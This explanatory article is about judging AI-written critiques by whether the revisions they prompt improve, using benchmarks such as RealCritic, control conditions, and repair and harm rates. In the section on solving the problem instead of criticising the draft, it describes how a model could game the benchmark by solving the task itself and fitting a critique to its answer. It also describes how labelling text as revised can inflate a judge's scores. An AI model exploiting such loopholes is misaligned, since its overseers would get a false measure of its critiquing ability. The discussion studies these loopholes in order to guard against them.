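# Judging a critique by whether it improves the revised work

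## Critiques, revisions and the idea of judging one by the other

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of work, often with advice on how to fix it. Teachers, editors and code reviewers have long written them. AI developers now also train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write critiques, usually of another model's output. The critic, who may be a person or a model, writes a critique of a draft. The reviser, who may also be either, reads the critique and rewrites the draft to produce a revision. The same model can be both critic and reviser, and often it wrote the draft too.

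*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, includes a small example. The task was to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king, who turns out to be Steve from the video game Minecraft. The draft placed the story in a medieval kingdom. The one-sentence critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The revision placed the kingdom in Minecraft and kept the rest almost word for word.

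One way to judge a critique is to check whether the revision made in response to it is better than the draft. This is difficult mainly because other things can also make a revision better or worse.

### Why developers want critics

People can no longer read everything that AI systems write. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It also cites Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as its model Claude generates it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes part of OpenAI's response, an automatic reviewer that checks every code change engineers propose inside the company.

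The work may be too hard to check even with unlimited time. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the worry that strong models will produce proofs, plans and code that people or weaker models cannot fully verify. In *Human AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues have the same worry about the people whose feedback developers rely on to keep AI systems safe.

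A critic can help here because checking one alleged fault is often much easier than checking a whole piece of work. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare confirming that a 50-page proof is valid throughout with deciding whether one step follows from the step before it. The first may be infeasible even when the second is manageable. They define a "witness" as something that establishes an error, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a test that a program fails, and that a reader can verify from a short excerpt. A confirmed witness proves the work wrong, but the work may still contain errors if a critic finds none. In fields where quality is a matter of taste, there may be no witnesses to find.

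The critic need not be able to do the task, either. Jin and colleagues argue that a weak critic can be useful by pointing in a general but correct direction, for instance by remarking that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking, and leaving a stronger reviser to work out the rest. This is a large part of the appeal: somebody who could neither produce the work nor certify it may still have something useful to tell the model that wrote it. (Critiques can also help a person who only has to judge the draft, with no revision at all.)

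### Why critiques are hard to grade

A developer who trains a critic needs a way to tell its good critiques from its bad ones. Unlike a sum, a critique usually can't be checked against an answer key, because critiquing is open-ended and has no single correct answer, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RealCritic*.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good. One critic replies with trolley cases, where many people's moral intuitions depend on more than the consequences. Another replies that the theory struggles when the amounts of good are infinite. Both objections are sensible. The first is more central to the theory but rests on intuition, while the second is more peripheral but harder to dispute. How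 much an objection matters also depends on what the draft already contains, because the point about infinity becomes nearly irrelevant if the proposer has limited the theory to finite cases.

Critiques of code are also hard to compare. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ask whether a critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim is better or worse than a critique of the same program that contains no errors but offers only two minor quibbles. There is no obvious way to weigh a missed bug against a false alarm, so they asked raters about several qualities separately, including comprehensiveness, invented bugs, nitpicking and overall helpfulness.

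A judge can also mistake a plausible critique for a strong one. One item in the collection by Cooper and colleagues is a trick argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". According to another, the "ought" is in the second premise, because to call all her beliefs true is to endorse her moral beliefs too. The two critiques begin with nearly the same sentence and sound about equally learned. But the first is wrong, because a statement that somebody holds a belief is purely factual, whatever the belief is about. Three expert raters put its strength between 0 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave the second critique full marks. Claude Opus 4, acting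 as a judge, gave the first critique 0.9.

Experts also disagree with each other. In that project, large initial disagreements most often arose because experts read the position or the critique differently, or differed on how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Discussion settled most of these disagreements, but it took hours.

Researchers have tried to build an answer key anyway. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) starts from an ideal "reference critique", accurate and thorough, and breaks critiques into the smallest pieces of information that make sense on their own, so that a grader can count them. But somebody has to write the reference critique first, and the original problem was the lack of a person or model that could find every fault in the work. McAleese and colleagues got part of an answer key by paying programmers to insert bugs into code and write down what they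 had done. A grader then knows at least one thing the critic ought to find, but not what else might be wrong.

A shortcut is to have the critic end by judging whether the draft is right or wrong, and to compare that verdict with the draft's known status. Tang and colleagues object that a model can get the verdict right while its analysis is useless. For example, a critic would pass if it correctly called a proof invalid but blamed the wrong line.

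### From the text of a critique to its effect

In all of these methods, the grader sees the task, the draft and the critique, but not the revision that follows. The judging instructions in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) are typical. A language model scores the critique from 1 to 10 on whether it is specific, whether a reviser could act on it, whether it puts the most important problems first, whether it is true to the draft, whether it covers the main weaknesses, and whether its framing is constructive. These criteria are reasonable, but several of them are predictions. Calling a critique "actionable", for example, predicts that someone could act on it, which can be tested.

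Judging a critique by its effect requires carrying out the revision. Tang and colleagues borrow terms from control engineering, calling it "open-loop" to judge a critique in isolation and "closed-loop" to judge it by the correction that results. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training models with human critiques, uses both methods, on the grounds that comparison with reference critiques does not fully capture whether a critique contains information that a reviser can act on.

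The trial involves four objects, and the notation of Kim and colleagues serves for all of them:

- x, the task, such as a question or a request for a program;
- y0, the draft;
- c, the critique;
- y1, the revision, which the reviser writes after seeing x, y0 and c.

It also needs a score, S, which is any rule that turns a piece of work into a number. For a program, S might be the share of tests that it passes. For a mathematics problem it might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and for an essay it might be a mark from a human or AI judge. The revision gain is then the score of the revision minus the score of the draft:

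revision gain = S(y1) − S(y0)

The critique c does not appear in this formula because S applies only to the work. The method is attractive because it replaces the hard question of what makes a critique good with the easier question of what makes a program or an answer good. But a number calculated without reference to the critique cannot show by itself what the critique contributed.

Uptake, the extent to which the revision carries out what the critique asked for, helps fill the gap. Kim and colleagues, who call it adherence, have a judge look at all four objects and rate whether the reviser dealt with the main requests, dealt with them fully, understood them as the critic meant them, and made more than cosmetic changes. They tell the judge to ignore whether the result is any good. Software teams use a rougher measure, which is how often a review comment leads to a code change. Trębacz and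 colleagues report that when OpenAI's automatic reviewer leaves a comment, the code's author responds with a change in 52.7% of cases. This figure does not measure how much the code improved.

### A worked example

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their critic with a short programming task, and a version of it makes a convenient trial. The task x is to write a Python function that opens a file, but only if the file lies inside a folder named /safedir. Here is a draft, y0, with a bug of the kind their critic caught:

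```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

The function finds the file's full path and checks that it begins with the characters "/safedir". In the critique c, the critic warns that a startswith() check is insecure because users could bypass it with similarly named folders or with symlinks (folder entries that redirect to a file elsewhere). The critic recommends os.path.commonpath, which compares whole folder names, or a more robust method.

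Suppose the reviser does what the critic recommended by name and changes one line:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([full, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

Four tests, run on the draft and again on the revision, supply the score. Assume that all four files exist.

| File requested | Correct behaviour | Draft y0 | Revision y1 |
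|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | open | pass | pass |
| /etc/passwd | refuse | pass | pass |
| /safedir_old/keys.txt | refuse | fail | pass |
| /safedir/link, a symlink to /etc/passwd | refuse | fail | fail |

The draft scores 2 out of 4 and the revision 3 out of 4, so the revision gain is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The draft wrongly accepts the folder /safedir_old because its name begins with the same characters as /safedir, and the revision correctly rejects it. The revision still lets the symlink through because abspath does not follow symlinks to their real destination. The critic mentioned symlinks, but the function it named does not handle them.

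A more knowledgeable reviser would have noticed the word "symlinks" and also replaced abspath with realpath, which does follow them. That revision passes all four tests, for a gain of 0.5 from the same critique. The gain depends just as much on the choice of tests. Without the /safedir_old test, the code would score 2 out of 3 both before and after the one-line repair, and a correct, useful critique would show a gain of zero.

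Trials like this also occur outside toy problems. In a case from *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a paper on generating web pages, the critic found that a voting page revealed the results too early and lacked an identifier it needed to update votes. The reviser fixed both faults, and the two checks they affected went from fail to pass.

### The inference, and how it can fail

The test assumes, as Tang and colleagues state outright, that a good critique should naturally lead to a more accurate solution. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, build their method on nearly the same statement. But inferring that a critique was useful because the revision improved reverses this premise, and is safe only if nothing else could have produced the improvement. Concluding that a critique was useless because the revision did not improve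 is safe only if the premise has no exceptions.

The quality of a revision does not always reflect the quality of the critique. Kim and colleagues note that a capable reviser may improve the work without following the critique, and that valid criticism may not improve the work because the reviser cannot carry it out. Jin and colleagues likewise warn that a correct revision can follow a vague or irrelevant critique.

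So a gain can appear when the critique deserves little credit or none:

- The reviser might have improved the draft just as much on a second attempt with no critique, which is why a careful tester also measures the attributable gain, the part left over after subtracting what the reviser achieves alone.
- The critic might have solved the task afresh and put the answer in the critique, leaving the reviser only to copy it.
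- The score might have gone up by luck, or because the judge liked some change that did not make the work better.

And a critique with something right and useful in it can be followed by no gain, or by a loss:

- The reviser might not understand the criticism, or might lack the skill to act on it.
- The reviser might understand it perfectly well and ignore it.
- The reviser might also obey a mistaken or needless point in the same critique and spoil something that was fine.
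- The reviser might fix the fault and break another part of the work in the process.
- The score might be blind to the repair, as with a bug that no test covers.
- The draft might already have had the top score, so that even an accurate critique had no room to raise it.

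## How a critique is scored by the revision it produces

To test a critic, the tester chooses some drafts, obtains a critique of each, obtains a revision written in response, scores the revisions, and combines the scores into one figure for the critic. The tester's choices can greatly affect this figure. For example, the same critic can appear helpful with some drafts and harmful with others.

Tang and colleagues built RealCritic, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), around this trial. They released it in January 2025 after finding fault with an older benchmark.

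### Right verdicts, poor critiques

The older benchmark, CriticBench, passes any critique that ends with the right verdict on the draft. Tang and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write such critiques for 100 competition mathematics problems, and asked graduate students in technical subjects to judge the analysis. The students checked whether critiques that correctly marked a solution wrong had identified the actual error, and whether those that correctly marked a solution right had wrongly faulted a sound step.

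The critic reached the right verdict in 81.3% of critiques. However, 26.0% of all critiques had the right verdict but were low quality, so almost a third of the critiques that CriticBench would pass were bad.

The other half of the audit is less convincing. When a critique's verdict was wrong, the students judged only whether its analysis contradicted that verdict. A critique that praised every step of a wrong solution and then called the solution correct was consistent, so it counted as high quality. Under this rule, 14.6% of critiques had a wrong verdict but were rated high quality, and that rating is not evidence of merit. The 26.0% figure does not depend on this rule.

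Grading the text of a critique more carefully seems to work better. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CriticEval*, had two models revise drafts using feedback from three sources: Llama2-70B-Chat, InternLM2-20B-Chat, and reference feedback that people had checked and corrected. GPT-4 graded the feedback from 1 to 10. For both revisers, better feedback went with better corrections. On mathematics and coding, with InternLM2 as the reviser, the results were:

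| Source of feedback | Grade of feedback | Corrections that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 2.24 | 7.15% |
| InternLM2-20B-Chat | 7.53 | 10.33% |
| Human-checked reference | 8.00 | 50.50% |

Corrections rose very unevenly with the feedback grade. A five-point rise in the grade came with about three more corrections per hundred, and the last half point came with forty more. One possible reason for the large jump is answer leakage, where a critique gives the reviser the answer to copy, because GPT-4 had the correct answers when it drafted the reference feedback for these tasks. Lan and colleagues also assigned every reference a grade of 8.00 by convention. On open-ended tasks such as translation and chat, the gains were smaller and smoother. With Llama2 as the reviser, the corrections scored 5.54, 6.32 and 7.11 out of 10. With only three sources and two revisers, this is early and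 fairly thin evidence that good feedback and good corrections go together.

### Choosing the drafts

RealCritic has 2,093 questions with known answers, taken from eight existing test sets. Five contain mathematics problems with free-form answers: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems), College Math, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The other three are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and MMLU-STEM (school and university science), and GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions).

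To collect the drafts, Tang and colleagues ran a pool of mostly small and mid-sized open models on the questions and dropped any question that every model got right. They then picked about equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. When several models had failed a question, they took the strongest model's attempt, because it usually contained enough reasoning for a critic to find the mistake. One example asks for the probability of getting fewer than two heads in three coin flips. A weak model answers 1/6 with almost no reasoning. A stronger one lists all the outcomes but wrongly includes those with exactly two heads and gets 7/8, so a critic can point to the faulty line.

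For correct solutions, they preferred the weakest model that succeeded, whose steps were more likely to be muddled. These choices make the test demanding, but they also make the collection of drafts unusual. In practice, a critic would rarely see a set of drafts in which exactly half are wrong.

Tang and colleagues use these ready-made drafts for what they call cross-critique, in which a model criticises other models' work. In self-critique, the model first answers the question and then criticises its own answer. Either can also run iteratively, over several rounds, with a follow-up message that asks whether the model is sure of its critique and tells it to analyse everything again without copying.

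### Obtaining the critique and the revision

The model under test writes the critique and the revision in one reply. It is prompted to go through the solution step by step, stop at the first error, explain it, and suggest a fix. It then writes a corrected solution that keeps the steps before the error. If it finds no error, it repeats the original answer.

In the notation of x for the task, y0 for the draft, c for the critique and y1 for the revision, the RealCritic score is:

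performance = E[ I(y1) ], where (c, y1) ~ P(x, y0, p)

Here P is the model under test and p is the prompt. I(y1) is 1 if the final answer in the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the average over the questions. The formula omits the draft's score, so it measures the final accuracy of the revisions rather than the revision gain. The gain is this accuracy minus the draft accuracy, which is the model's own first-try accuracy in self-critique and about 50% in cross-critique. A model that approved every draft unchanged in cross-critique would therefore score about 50%.

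Final scores can mislead when the drafts differ. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* reports that, with its proposed critic, revised web pages scored 38.5 on average after the shortest critiques and 54.0 after the longest. However, the drafts that received long critiques may have been different to begin with. The paper treats the pattern as descriptive because nobody controlled critique length.

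### What RealCritic found

Tang and colleagues tested six models from 2024, all far behind those of late 2026. These are the averages over the eight tasks, in percent, with changes in percentage points (a few differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding):

| Model | First answers | After self-critique | Change | Cross-critique | Gain over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | −4.3 | 55.8 | +5.8 |
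| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | −1.8 | 61.0 | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | −5.1 | 58.7 | +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | −2.9 | 57.2 | +7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | −4.6 | 55.1 | +5.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | +3.3 | 65.6 | +15.6 |

Five of the six models made their own work worse on average. The exception was o1-mini, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before replying. Tang and colleagues take its result as a sign that reasoning models are much better critics.

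The self-critique result is weaker support for that than it looks. In self-critique, o1-mini gained most on ARC (from 68.1% to 87.5%) and College Math (from 20.1% to 44.1%). Its first answers on those two tasks were far worse than those of the other models, which began at 87% or more on ARC and 40% or more on College Math. So self-critique mostly brought o1-mini up to where the others had started. On the remaining tasks, it lost about 2.9 points on average. Its lead in cross-critique doesn't have this problem, since every model received the same drafts.

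The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In cross-critique, every model gained at least 34 points on GSM8K, but all of them fell below 50% on GPQA, where they would have scored higher by leaving the drafts unchanged. Some of the small differences are too small to mean much. Llama's 1.1-point loss on ARC, for instance, comes to three questions out of 263. Over repeated rounds, three of the models got steadily worse, while o1-mini kept most of its advantage.

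### Solving the problem instead of criticising the draft

A model could do well on this test without being a good critic. It could ignore the draft, solve the problem, and write a critique to match its own answer. This would have been a good strategy for four of the six models, which got more questions right on their own than when correcting other models' drafts. For Qwen2.5-72B-Math the difference was almost nine points.

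Tang and colleagues anticipated this and wrote a check for it. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, reads each reply and flags it if the solution comes before the critique, or if the critic identifies an error and then avoids it by supplying its own solution. Human experts reviewed 100 sampled replies and found that 98% followed the required pattern, so Tang and colleagues left the check out of the regular scoring.

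That is reassuring about the form of the replies, but less so about how the models found the answers. A reply can put the critique first and still rest on a solution the model worked out beforehand. This is especially hard to rule out for o1-mini, because most of its reasoning is hidden.

Other researchers put the safeguard in the prompts, though a model may not follow them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) forbids the critic to produce a new answer. *EnGRICH* uses separate models as critic and reviser, and its prompt tells the reviser to change only what the critique addresses and not to solve the question again from scratch.

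Even an honest reply depends on two skills, because the same model both criticises and corrects. A model that spots an error but then gets the algebra wrong scores zero, just like a model that missed the error. Separating the two skills requires changing the critic and the reviser one at a time, as Kim and colleagues do.

### Keys, tests and judges

An answer key is the easiest scorer to apply and the least open to dispute, but it checks only the final answer. In one RealCritic example, a very small model is asked for the number of decimal digits in 1/2^10 and correctly answers ten, but its reasoning is faulty because it multiplies the base by its number of digits. If a critic exposed the error and the reviser replaced it with a proper argument, the score would stay at 1. A multiple-choice key can also reward a guess. On a question with four options, a reviser who learns only that the original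 answer was wrong has a one-in-three chance of guessing the right one.

The score also depends on what counts as the reviser's answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied models that revise their answers without a separate critique. In some runs, the model had to reply KEEP or CHANGE and then give an answer. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, accuracy was 37.1% under the rule for applying those replies, and 0.0% when a program extracted answers from the second reply and scored them directly. The difference came from the scoring method rather than the quality of the corrections.

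For code, a tester can run the revision against unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. Scoring by the share of tests passed can capture partial progress, but often a program has to pass every test to count. *EnGRICH* applies that rule to HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems. Under that rule, the one-line repair to the function for opening files in /safedir would score zero, since the symlink test still fails.

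Essays and advice have no key and no tests, so testers usually turn to a model as judge. For 500 hard prompts from a set called Arena-Hard, *EnGRICH* uses GPT-5.5 to compare each final response with a fixed reference answer. The judge sees the pair in both orders, and a response earns 1 for a win, half for a tie and 0 for a loss. (The resulting gain belongs to more than the critique. The critic first selects two of eight candidate answers, and the baseline is a single direct answer, so good selection alone could produce a gain.)

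Showing both orders guards against position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) documented this bias in early judges, along with a preference for longer answers and signs of a preference for the judge's own writing. The preference for length is a problem in a revision trial because critics often ask for additions.

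Knowing that a text is a revision may also sway a judge, which the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls refinement-aware bias. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, measured this bias by adding a note to otherwise unchanged answers saying that someone had carefully revised them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the scores from Llama-3.1-8B rose by between 0.41 and 1.15 points, depending on the subject. Stronger judges seem less affected. Averaged over five kinds of favourable cue, the rise was 0.24 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 for GPT-4.1. A revision gain of half a point from a small judge could therefore come from the label, and the obvious precaution is to hide which text is the revision.

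Judges score corrections better when they have a reference to compare them with. When Lan and colleagues gave GPT-4 human-checked reference corrections, its scores correlated at 0.82 with human scores, close to the human average of 0.87.

A checklist narrows the judge's task further. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides an average of about ten yes-or-no questions for each of 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays, and GPT-4.1 answers them for each revision. Experts with doctorates approved 96.1% of the items they reviewed. But in the benchmark's "guided" mode, the feedback consists of the checklist items that the last attempt failed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% after five turns in this mode, which shows that a strong reviser can meet criteria it has been given, but not that it can use an ordinary critique.

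### Counting repairs and damage

An average score conceals which drafts changed. When answers are simply right or wrong, each pair of draft and revision falls into one of four groups, known as transitions:

- right to right, where the reviser preserved a correct answer;
- right to wrong, where the reviser broke one;
- wrong to right, where the reviser repaired an error;
- wrong to wrong, where the error survived, or another replaced it.

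Two rates summarise them. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong drafts that are right after revision. The harm rate is the share of initially right drafts that are wrong after revision. If A is the share of drafts that were right at the start, then, as Zhang shows:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Take 1,000 drafts, of which 800 are right, and a recovery rate of 30%. The reviser repairs 60 of the 200 wrong drafts. The outcome then depends on the harm rate:

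| Transition | Harm rate 5% | Harm rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 760 | 720 |
| Right to wrong | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong to right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong to wrong | 140 | 140 |
| Accuracy after revision | 82% | 78% |

In the first case, the reviser repairs 60 drafts and breaks 40, for a net gain of 2 points. In the second, it also repairs 60 but breaks 80, for a net loss of 2 points. Repairs and breakages cancel out at a harm rate of 7.5%. Right drafts outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so revision produces a net gain only if the reviser breaks right drafts at less than a quarter of the rate at which it repairs wrong ones.

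If the same reviser gets 1,000 drafts of which only 500 are right, and the recovery rate stays at 30% and the harm rate at 10%, it repairs 150 drafts and breaks 50, a gain of 10 points. Only the mix of drafts has changed; the critiques and the reviser are the same.

In RealCritic, GPT-4o lost 1.5 points on GSM8K in self-critique and gained 34.6 in cross-critique. This may partly be because models miss their own mistakes and catch other people's, but GPT-4o also had much less room to improve in self-critique. It got 94.9% of its own first answers right, so it could have gained at most 5.1 points, compared with 50 in cross-critique.

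Tang and colleagues do count repairs and damage, but report both as shares of all drafts. Since about half the cross-critique drafts are wrong, a reported repair figure of 40% means a recovery rate of about 80%. They also ran three of the models on a separate set containing only wrong drafts, where the score equals the recovery rate. It averaged between 37.5% and 41.5%, and was below 20% on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. Such a set can measure repair but not harm, because it contains no correct drafts that a critique could damage.

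Very different behaviour can also produce nearly identical net results. Zhang describes two models that revised their answers to the same 1,319 GSM8K questions. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 because it corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 right answers wrong.

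A similar count is possible for open-ended work if a judge compares each revision with its draft. *CriticGen* (2026), which trains a model to turn evaluations into revisions, reports that 73.17% of its revised answers improved under the relevant criterion, 20.11% stayed the same and 6.72% got worse. It adds the first two figures to get a "non-degradation rate". A high rate doesn't by itself show improvement, because a reviser that returned every draft unchanged would score 100%.

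A change from a wrong answer to a right one does not prove that the first answer was repaired. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) includes transition counts for a method that generates its final answer independently of the first one. Some of the method's answers still count as moving from wrong to right, because a second attempt can succeed where the first failed.

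## What the reviser would have improved without the critique

The reviser might have improved the draft somewhat even without the critique. To find out how much, a tester can have the same reviser rewrite the same draft with no critique and compare the two revisions.

### Why a second attempt can be better

Part of the reason is luck. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may fail a problem once and solve it the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

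1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. But this only helps someone who can tell which attempt succeeded, for instance by running tests. A single fresh attempt, accepted without checking, is on average no better than the first.

A reviser can also read the finished draft, which the writer could not do while writing it, so flaws such as a missing conclusion are easier to notice. The request for a revision can help too, because it suggests that the first answer was wrong or could be better.

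Scores can even rise when the work stays the same. Suppose a tester picks out the drafts that got the lowest marks from a somewhat erratic judge. Some of these drafts are bad, and others got low marks by chance. If the judge marks the same drafts again, the average will probably go up. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

A direct revision, which the same reviser makes from the same draft without a critique, benefits from all of this as well. Subtracting its score gives the attributable gain:

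attributable gain = S(revision with the critique) − S(direct revision)

The draft's score cancels out of the attributable gain because both revisions start from the same draft. If the draft scores 60, the direct revision 66, and the revision with the critique 68, the revision gain is 8 (68 − 60) but the attributable gain is only 2 (68 − 66).

The attributable gain can also be negative. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had seven open models translate sentences from parliamentary records and then revise their translations. The drafts averaged 83.46 out of 100 on an automatic quality measure. A second pass without feedback raised the score slightly, while revising with feedback from a model that had evaluated the translation lowered it to 82.13. The feedback therefore did slightly more harm than the 1.33-point drop shows, since the translators could have improved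 their drafts a little on their own. However, the experiment did not test critiques at their best, because the evaluators' main job was to give a score, and Liu and colleagues passed on whatever explanation came with it.

### Five kinds of control

Direct revision is the basic control, but testers also use others, which account for different things:

| Control | What the reviser gets | What the control accounts for |
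|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The task only | Luck, and the choice of the best of several attempts |
| Direct revision | The task and the draft | The benefit of having a draft to improve |
| Generic critique | The same, plus a fixed text that would suit any draft | The effect of receiving some feedback |
| Shuffled critique | The same, plus a real critique of a different draft | The critic's style, length and general advice |
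| Equal computing budget | Any of the above, with as much computing as the critic and reviser used together | The extra computing that a critique costs |

"Generic critique" can mean either a request to improve qualities such as clarity and relevance, or a bare statement that the answer is wrong. If testers make that statement only when it is true, it gives the reviser real information, and it may be all that a capable reviser needs.

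A shuffled critique, meaning one written for a different draft, controls for more than a generic critique does, but it may be a weaker baseline. Its advice can mislead the reviser and make the result worse than a revision made with no critique. Comparing the real critique only with the shuffled one would then overstate how much the real critique helped, so it is safer to report the comparison with no critique as well.

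The amount of computation matters because a developer who does without a critic can use the computation saved to make more attempts and keep the best one. This is realistic only if the developer can tell which attempt is best.

### The first comparisons

Saunders and colleagues compared revision guided by a critique with direct revision in their 2022 work on summaries, the source of the Minecraft example. They trained five models of differing ability on human examples of both. The same model wrote the summary, the critique and the revision, and it could keep the original summary if it estimated that the revision was more likely to contain flaws. The researchers measured how often the result beat the original summary.

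Revising with a critique appeared to work better than revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most likely to be helpful. Choosing from more critiques seemed to work better still, though the results were noisy. The smallest models gained little or nothing from either kind of revision, and they did especially badly at revising from critiques when they could not keep the original.

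Writing several critiques and using only one takes extra computing, so Saunders and colleagues also tried using that computing in other ways. Writing eight summaries from scratch and keeping the best worked about as well as revising from a selected critique, and keeping the best of eight revisions written without a critique was possibly better. They concluded that critiques might not be competitive once computing is taken into account.

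The comparison with eight direct revisions puts the critiques at a slight disadvantage. In that condition the model chose among finished revisions, whereas with critiques it had to choose before revising. Revising from all eight critiques and keeping the best result would be a closer match, but it would take more compute.

Later in 2022, another group of researchers made the same comparison while trying to make chatbots less harmful. The chatbot criticised its own harmful answers and rewrote them, and a separate model scored the results for harmlessness. With small chatbots, revisions that followed a critique generally scored higher than revisions made without one. With large chatbots, they scored only very slightly higher, with no noticeable difference. When the researchers read examples from the largest chatbot, they found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its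 revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts.

One likely reason is that the standard revision instruction was already to remove harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the chatbot recommends an app. A capable model that has just read that instruction hardly needs a critique to find the problem. So the control without a critique was closer to a generic critique than to a neutral request for another try. A flawed summary, by contrast, could have left out or misreported anything in the story, and an instruction to improve it doesn't identify the error.

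### Guessing again with a reliable checker

In those experiments, models chose which critiques and revisions to use or scored the results. Problems with definite answers allow a stricter test, because a program can check every attempt. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, gave GPT-4 a hundred problems of each of four kinds:

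- Game of 24, where the aim is to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic;
- graph colouring, where the aim is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match;
- Blocksworld, where the aim is to plan a series of moves that rearranges some blocks;
- Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version in which the moves have unrelated names such as "succumb".

If the checker rejected an answer, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. It could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Depending on the condition, the feedback said only that the answer was wrong, or named the first error, or listed every error. In another condition there was no feedback at all. GPT-4 simply got the original question again each time, with no record of its earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. These are the percentages of problems solved:

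| Task | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

(Game of 24 has no "all errors" condition because there is only one error to report, the wrong total.)

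Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback made very little difference, and that the improvement came largely from having enough guesses and a reliable checker. The results on three of the four tasks support this. On those three, naming the errors worked no better than just saying "wrong", except for a two-point difference on Game of 24 that could easily be chance. Making 25 fresh attempts also solved more problems than any kind of feedback.

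Fresh attempts also take less compute. With a full history, the model rereads one earlier attempt in the second round, two in the third and fourteen in the fifteenth, for a total of 105 rereadings. Fresh attempts require no rereading, so 25 of them may take less compute than 15 rounds of feedback.

But the conclusion does not fit Blocksworld, where the content of the feedback clearly mattered. Naming the first error led to success on 87% of problems, against 60% for a bare "wrong", 68% for 15 fresh attempts and 72% for 25. With only a hundred problems per condition, differences of a few points mean little, but these are larger. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, the 27-point lead over a bare "wrong" is about four and a half times its standard error, and the 15-point lead over 25 fresh attempts is more than two and a half times its standard error.

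It is less clear why Blocksworld should be different. Plans may be easier to repair one step at a time. A model told which move is illegal can replace it and keep the moves before it. Being told that an expression equals 12 instead of 24 gives little idea of what to try next, and changing one colour in a network can cause a new clash elsewhere. However, detailed feedback didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, which also involves plans. GPT-4 may have been able to use the feedback only when the moves had meaningful names.

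GPT-4 solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems when given 15 independent attempts at each. It would have solved nearly all of them if it had a 40% chance on every problem. Presumably it solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and more attempts do little for the ones it almost never solves. A critique has the most to add on those problems, but an average over all problems can hide that benefit.

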